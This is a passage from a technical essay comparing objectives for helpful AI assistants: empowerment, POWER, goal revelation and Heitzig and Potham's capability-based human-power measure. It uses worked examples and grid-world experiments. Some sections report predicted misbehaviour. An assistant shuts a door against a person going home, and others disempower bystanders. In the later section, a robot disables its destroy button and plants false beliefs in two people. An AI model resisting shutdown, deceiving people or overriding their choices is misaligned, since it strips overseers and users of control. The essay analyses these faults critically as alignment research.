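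Supporters of the objective reply that a restriction can increase empowerment in the long run. A fence at the top of a staircase removes the option of jumping, but it prevents death or injury, which would remove far more options. Someone who arranges in advance to have no access to an addictive drug gives up one option to protect many others.

The reply is right about the fence, but the assistant uses the same calculation when it shuts the door. If the home were replaced with a fatal fall, every number above would stay the same. In both cases the barrier lowers the person's current score from 3 bits to 2.81, and it is worthwhile only because the assistant predicts that she will otherwise end up in a state with no options. The formula does not distinguish a state she would hate to be in from one she has been trying to reach.

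Supporters also say that the assistant should use its own knowledge of the world, so that it fences off the stairs even if a child doesn't understand the danger. That seems sensible for a child, but better predictions make matters worse for an adult on her way home, because the assistant can be surer that she will use the door. The objective also gives no weight to whether anyone asked for a restriction, as the person who avoids the drug did by choosing her own.

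### Control over things that nobody wants

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example that has nothing to do with timing. A person stands in a hub surrounded by four rooms, and her goal is to get into one of them. The hub also has a board of seven on-off switches, which are irrelevant to all of her possible goals. A robot chooses between a setting where the switches work but the doors to the rooms are blocked, and one where the doors work but the switches are frozen.

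Over three steps, she has more empowerment if the board works than if the doors do. With the board, she can flip one of the seven switches or wait at each step, which gives 8 choices per step and 512 distinguishable paths, or 9 bits. With the doors, she can enter one of four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hub throughout, which gives 13 paths, or 3.70 bits.

These figures use trajectory empowerment, which counts whole paths. Counting only final states gives the same ranking. After three steps she can have flipped any set of up to three switches, and there are 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 such sets, so the board scores 6 bits. With working doors she can be in five places, which is 2.32 bits. The board wins at every other horizon too:

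| Steps | Board, final states | Doors, final states | Board, whole paths | Doors, whole paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 2.32 bits | 3 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 4.86 bits | 2.32 bits | 6 bits | 3.17 bits |
| 3 | 6 bits | 2.32 bits | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| 7 | 7 bits | 2.32 bits | 21 bits | 4.86 bits |
| 10 | 7 bits | 2.32 bits | 30 bits | 5.36 bits |

A discounted sum over horizons can't reverse a ranking that holds at every horizon. In general, the board ranks higher at every horizon if it has more switches than there are rooms.

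POWER doesn't necessarily do better. If every state has an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1, then for a very patient person the board has a POWER of 128/129, or 0.99, and the doors have 5/6, or 0.83. Everything she could do with the doors has a counterpart on the board, since flipping one switch and leaving it alone is like entering one room and staying there. The doors have higher POWER only if the distribution of rewards reflects that nobody cares about the switches.

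Effective empowerment, which uses the person's actual behaviour, scores this case correctly as long as she keeps trying the doors. Her attempts have no effect while the doors are blocked, so she exercises no influence and the board scores zero. But if she gives up and starts playing with the switches, the board's score rises above zero.

### From empowerment to attainment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues place the example within a general ordering of three measures. Empowerment, in its closed-loop whole-path form, is at one end. Capability, the discounted probability that a person would attain a given goal if they pursued it, is at the other. Goal revelation is between them. It is the mutual information between a person's goal and the path the world then takes, or how much someone who watched the whole path would learn about the goal. If a person has N equally likely goals, goal revelation can't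 exceed log₂ N bits.

With the influence that she actually exercises as a further step, the ordering is

floor from capability ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence exercised ≤ empowerment

The last inequality holds because her actual behaviour is one of the ways of acting that empowerment takes the maximum over. The middle one holds because her goal affects the world only through her actions. For the first, imagine an observer who guesses that her goal was whichever one she attained. If people usually attain their goals, the observer is usually right, so the path must carry information about the goal. A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a number. If people attain their goals with average probability c, and no path satisfies two goals, then for c of at least 1/N the floor is

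log₂ N − H(c) − (1 − c) log₂ (N − 1)

where H(c) is the entropy of an event with probability c.

In the example with three steps, the four quantities are:

| | Floor from capability | Goal revelation | Influence exercised | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 9 bits |
| Doors work | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3.70 bits |

High capability therefore guarantees high revelation and high empowerment, but high empowerment guarantees neither of the others.

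High revelation doesn't guarantee capability either. Suppose a machine has a button for tea and a button for coffee. It delivers the right drink nine times in ten and otherwise delivers nothing. An observer learns 0.9 bits about what the customer wanted, and the lower bound implied by capability is 0.53 bits. If someone swaps the wires so that each button gives the other drink, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits. Empowerment is also unchanged, because it depends on what someone who knew about the wires could do. But capability falls from 0.9 for each drink to zero, because a customer who trusts the labels never gets the right drink.

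Revelation might still be useful for monitoring. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a lower bound on it from two averages that an operator could compute from records of a system's use, provided the records include what people were trying to do. One is the share of attempts that succeed, P. The other is K, the average number of the N possible goals that an attempt satisfies, intended or not. The bound is

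P log₂ [ P / (K/N) ] + (1 − P) log₂ [ (1 − P) / (1 − K/N) ]

If people have four possible goals, achieve the right one 90% of the time and satisfy one goal per attempt on average, the bound is 1.37 bits. But the bound would still be 0.42 bits if the system always delivered one of the three wrong outcomes, so the operator also has to check that people succeed more often than chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on this number, because that would corrupt the measurement.

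They also compared the measures in random one-step worlds where every outcome was somebody's possible goal and no wires were crossed. Even there, empowerment and revelation ranked the same state best out of 50 only 58% of the time. For two states drawn at random, empowerment and capability give the same ranking roughly 79% of the time. So empowerment is a fair guide to capability when all outcomes matter, but the board shows that it can be a very bad one when only some do.

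### Harm to other people

An assistant may also help one person at another's expense. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tests how often this happens in 5-by-5 grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. Each world has a user, a bystander and an assistant that learns to help only the user. The user and the bystander each take the shortest route to their own goal, and get a new one elsewhere when they reach it.

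The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The weakest has a body and can push boxes next to it, and another can also pull them. The other two have no body and can move any box at any time, and one of them can also freeze the bystander for three steps. In each layout, the researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help with the user's inferred goal.

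They counted a bystander as disempowered if her total empowerment over an episode was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The results were:

| Assistant | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Has a body, pushes boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Has a body, pushes and pulls boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Has no body, moves any box | 31% | 58% |
| Has no body, moves any box, can freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

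The empowerment maximiser did less harm than goal inference in every row, but the difference is statistically significant only in the last two. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against serving one person and ignoring everyone else than against empowerment in particular.

The assistant harmed the bystander in several ways. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there under the empowerment objective, but not under goal inference. In another, the assistant arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. In a third, boxes trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never let her out because the user did not need that corner.

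The 27% figure may be low partly because of how the researchers computed empowerment. Their estimate assumes that the bystander moves at random, so the assistant already expects her to get in the way sometimes and gains less by freezing her. The researchers suggest this explanation but don't test it. The estimate also varies only the first of the user's three actions and draws the other two at random, so it measures how much one move affects the user's position three steps later. This is much narrower than three-step empowerment.

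All the experiments used a horizon of three steps, so they don't show how the rates would change with a longer one. But changing the horizon doesn't make the assistant consider someone its objective leaves out. The paper proves that the bystander loses overall if the assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough that her losses exceed any gains she makes elsewhere. The proof is little more than adding up her gains and losses, and it holds for any horizon.

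The obvious fix is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The researchers tried this on 110 layouts in which people also had to fetch a key before entering their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. When the assistant maximised the sum instead, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals, while the bystander reached more. Someone has to decide how much the user should give up, and choosing a plain sum means weighting each person's bits of empowerment equally.

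### Capability as an objective

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective that starts from goals and includes everyone affected. The formulas below follow the revised version in their 2026 paper.

A goal g is a set of states, such as all the states in which a certain person is at home. Her capability for that goal is

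C(s, g) = 1 if s is in g

C(s, g) = γₕ × E [ C(s′, g) ] otherwise

where s′ is the next state, γₕ is her discount factor, and C is zero if the process has ended without her attaining the goal. The expectation uses the robot's model of what she would do if she wanted g. A goal that she would certainly attain in three steps has a capability of 0.73 at γₕ = 0.9, and one that she would attain half the time in one step has a capability of 0.45. The robot doesn't try to work out which goal she has. It asks the same question about every goal on a list.

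Her individual power combines the answers:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

If a person can attain k goals for certain and no others, the measure equals log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ must be above 1, which makes reliable goals count for more than the same total probability spread over unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is the natural value. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes scores 1 bit, while four goals, each of which she would attain half the time, score 0 bits.

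Most of this form follows from conditions that Heitzig and Potham place on the measure. For instance, adding a goal that a person can't attain must not change her power, and her powers in two unconnected areas of life must add up. But the conditions allow a family of formulas for the capability recursion, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest.

The next step combines people:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I)

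where the sum runs over everyone and ξ sets how strongly the measure favours those with little power. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes away one person's only choice, her term alone rises to 1, so no gain to the other person can make up for it. An assistant with this objective wouldn't leave a bystander in a corner to give the user a little more room.

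The protection weakens in a group. With three people at 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. Taking one person down to 0 bits while raising the other two above 2 bits each lowers the sum, so the robot would count that as an improvement. To ensure that gains to any k others never outweigh the loss of one person's last choice, ξ must be at least log₂ (k + 1), which is about 10 for a thousand people.

Finally, in the simplest version, the robot incurs a penalty of 2^(−ηP) at each step and tries to keep the total low, discounting future penalties by its own factor γᵣ. The exponent η makes it avoid periods of very low power, even if that means giving up periods of high power. The robot chooses better actions more often but not always, as a precaution against errors in the measure.

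### What would such an assistant do?

Most of the evidence consists of calculations on small models. In one, the robot decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. If she chooses among k options and her rationality is β, she picks the one she wants with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Her power is then highest at k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). For β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is 19 options, which give her 2.4 bits. With 100 options, she would make so many mistakes that her power would be only 1.5 bits. A robot maximising her empowerment would offer as many options as it could, because capacity is calculated as if she never made a mistake.

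The robot would also ask for confirmation before acting on an order. If the person makes a mistake 10% of the time and her discount factor is 0.99, the best policy is to ask once. In the 2025 version of the calculation, which didn't discount the final round of questions, the best policy was to ask twice. An empowerment maximiser has no reason to ask, since its formula leaves out human error.

Heitzig and Potham also predict that the robot would make binding commitments, such as labelling its buttons and always doing what the labels describe, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. It would tend to follow social norms for a similar reason.

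Other predictions are less reassuring. In one calculation, the robot can disable its pause button and its destroy button. The person can attain the equivalent of 100 goals with the robot's help, and has a 1% chance of pressing each button at every step. The robot leaves the pause button working unless she could attain only about one goal without the robot. It disables the destroy button no matter how many goals she could attain alone. If her chance of pressing the destroy button is 0.1% instead, the robot leaves it working only if she could attain at least about 92 of the 100 goals alone. A robot that overestimated its own usefulness would therefore resist shutdown more than it should.

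The robot might also deceive people. In another example, two people can each cooperate or hold out. Each attains her goal with probability 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/6 if both hold out. If only one cooperates, she succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other always succeeds. Each person therefore does best to do the opposite of what she expects from the other. A robot that can influence their beliefs would persuade each of them, falsely, that the other will hold out, so that both cooperate. With ζ = 2 and the other exponents at 1, this lowers the penalty from 10, when only one cooperates, to 3.6, so the robot prefers these false beliefs to true ones.

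Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in one simulated grid world. A locked door separated a person from the place she wanted to reach, and only the robot could fetch the key. The robot didn't know her goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. This shows that a robot can learn from the objective in a small world. It doesn't distinguish the effects of maximising capability from those of maximising empowerment, because a robot that maximised her empowerment over a long enough horizon would also have a reason to open the door. Heitzig and Potham didn't run such a robot for comparison.

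### Which faults does capability remove?

Capability gives the right result for the board of switches and the miswired drinks machine, provided that the list of goals includes the rooms and the drinks but not the switches. When the doors are blocked, the person can't enter any of the four rooms, however many switches she can flip.

It also removes the dependence on odd and even horizons, because a person attains a goal by reaching it at any time rather than at exactly step n. In the example of the ferry that alternates between a harbour and two islands, each of the three places counts as a goal. With γₕ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, the captain's power is 1.39 bits at the harbour and 1.30 bits at an island. Both values approach log₂ 3 as γₕ approaches 1.

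The timescale still has to be chosen, now through the discount factor. In the earlier world of two rooms joined by a long corridor, with every cell as a goal and ζ = 2, a person at γₕ = 0.9 has 4.24 bits in the middle of a room and 3.93 in the middle of the corridor. At γₕ = 0.99, she has 5.65 bits in the room and 5.67 in the corridor, so the ranking reverses. As γₕ approaches 1, both values approach log₂ 59, and the differences between positions again disappear. As with POWER, though, choosing a discount factor is less arbitrary than choosing n.

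Capability can still fail to reflect the path a person takes. Graduates with scholarship P or Q can each get to Lisbon, to Oslo, into nursing or into teaching. If goals are sets of those states, both graduates have the same power when they choose a city. Q scores higher only if the goals include combinations, such as living in Lisbon and then teaching, or if the robot adds up power over time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow for such combinations by defining a goal as a set of whole paths.

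The one-way door gets worse. Suppose the seven rooms and the home are the eight possible goals, the person is patient, and the product ξη is 1. The robot's penalty at each step is then 1 divided by the number of goals she can attain. This is 1/8 with the door open, 1/7 with it shut, and 1 once she is home. The robot shuts the door if her chance of leaving at each step is above

(1 − γᵣ) / (48 γᵣ)

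At γᵣ = 0.99 this is 0.02%, compared with 0.07% for an assistant that adds up empowerment. The strong aversion to very low power protects bystanders, but it also makes the robot less willing to let anyone use up their own options.

Heitzig and Potham apply the same form of calculation to a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. A robot with a discount factor of 0.99, helping someone who can attain 100 goals, would hand over the pill only if her chance of taking it at each step were below about one in a million. Most people would approve of that, but the only fact about comas that the calculation uses is that few goals are attainable in one, so it applies equally to any other irreversible choice a person might reasonably make.

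### What does capability need that empowerment doesn't?

Measuring capability requires a model of the world, as empowerment does, but also a list of goals, a model of human behaviour and at least one discount factor.

A goal-based measure depends on which goals are on the list. Heitzig and Potham require only that every state belongs to at least one goal, and they hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, without data about any particular person. They acknowledge that the result also depends on how fine-grained the goals are. If "be at home" is one goal and each arrangement of the switches is a separate goal, the switches dominate the measure. To avoid an arbitrary list, they suggest making every state a goal. In the example with the board, this would bring back the original problem, because each setting of the seven switches would again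 count as much as a room. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot maximising capability may be able to manipulate the choice of its own list.

When its model of human behaviour is accurate, the robot offers a manageable number of options and asks for confirmation. But errors in the model lead directly to bad treatment. If the robot takes a person's rationality to be β = 1 when it is 3, it will offer her about two options instead of 19. She will probably do well with two, so the robot has no immediate reason to suspect a mistake. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which training leads the robot to a convenient but inaccurate picture of what people can do.

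The objective also requires many value judgements. Besides the two discount factors, someone has to choose how much to favour reliable goals, weaker people, steady power over time and low uncertainty, and how hard the robot should maximise. Empowerment avoids most of these judgements, but only because it leaves out other people, human error and goals.

As a compromise, Heitzig and Potham mention replacing the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by the robot's changing beliefs about what the person wants. This could fix the problem with the one-way door. Suppose the robot assigns probability w to her goal being to be at home, and divides the rest equally among the seven rooms. Her weighted capability is w once she is home and 1 − w if the door is shut. If she would leave at once and the robot is very patient, it leaves the door open when w is above one half. With equal weights on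 all eight places, w is only 1/8, so the robot shuts the door. It needs good evidence that she wants to go home before it will let her, so it still has to infer her goal.
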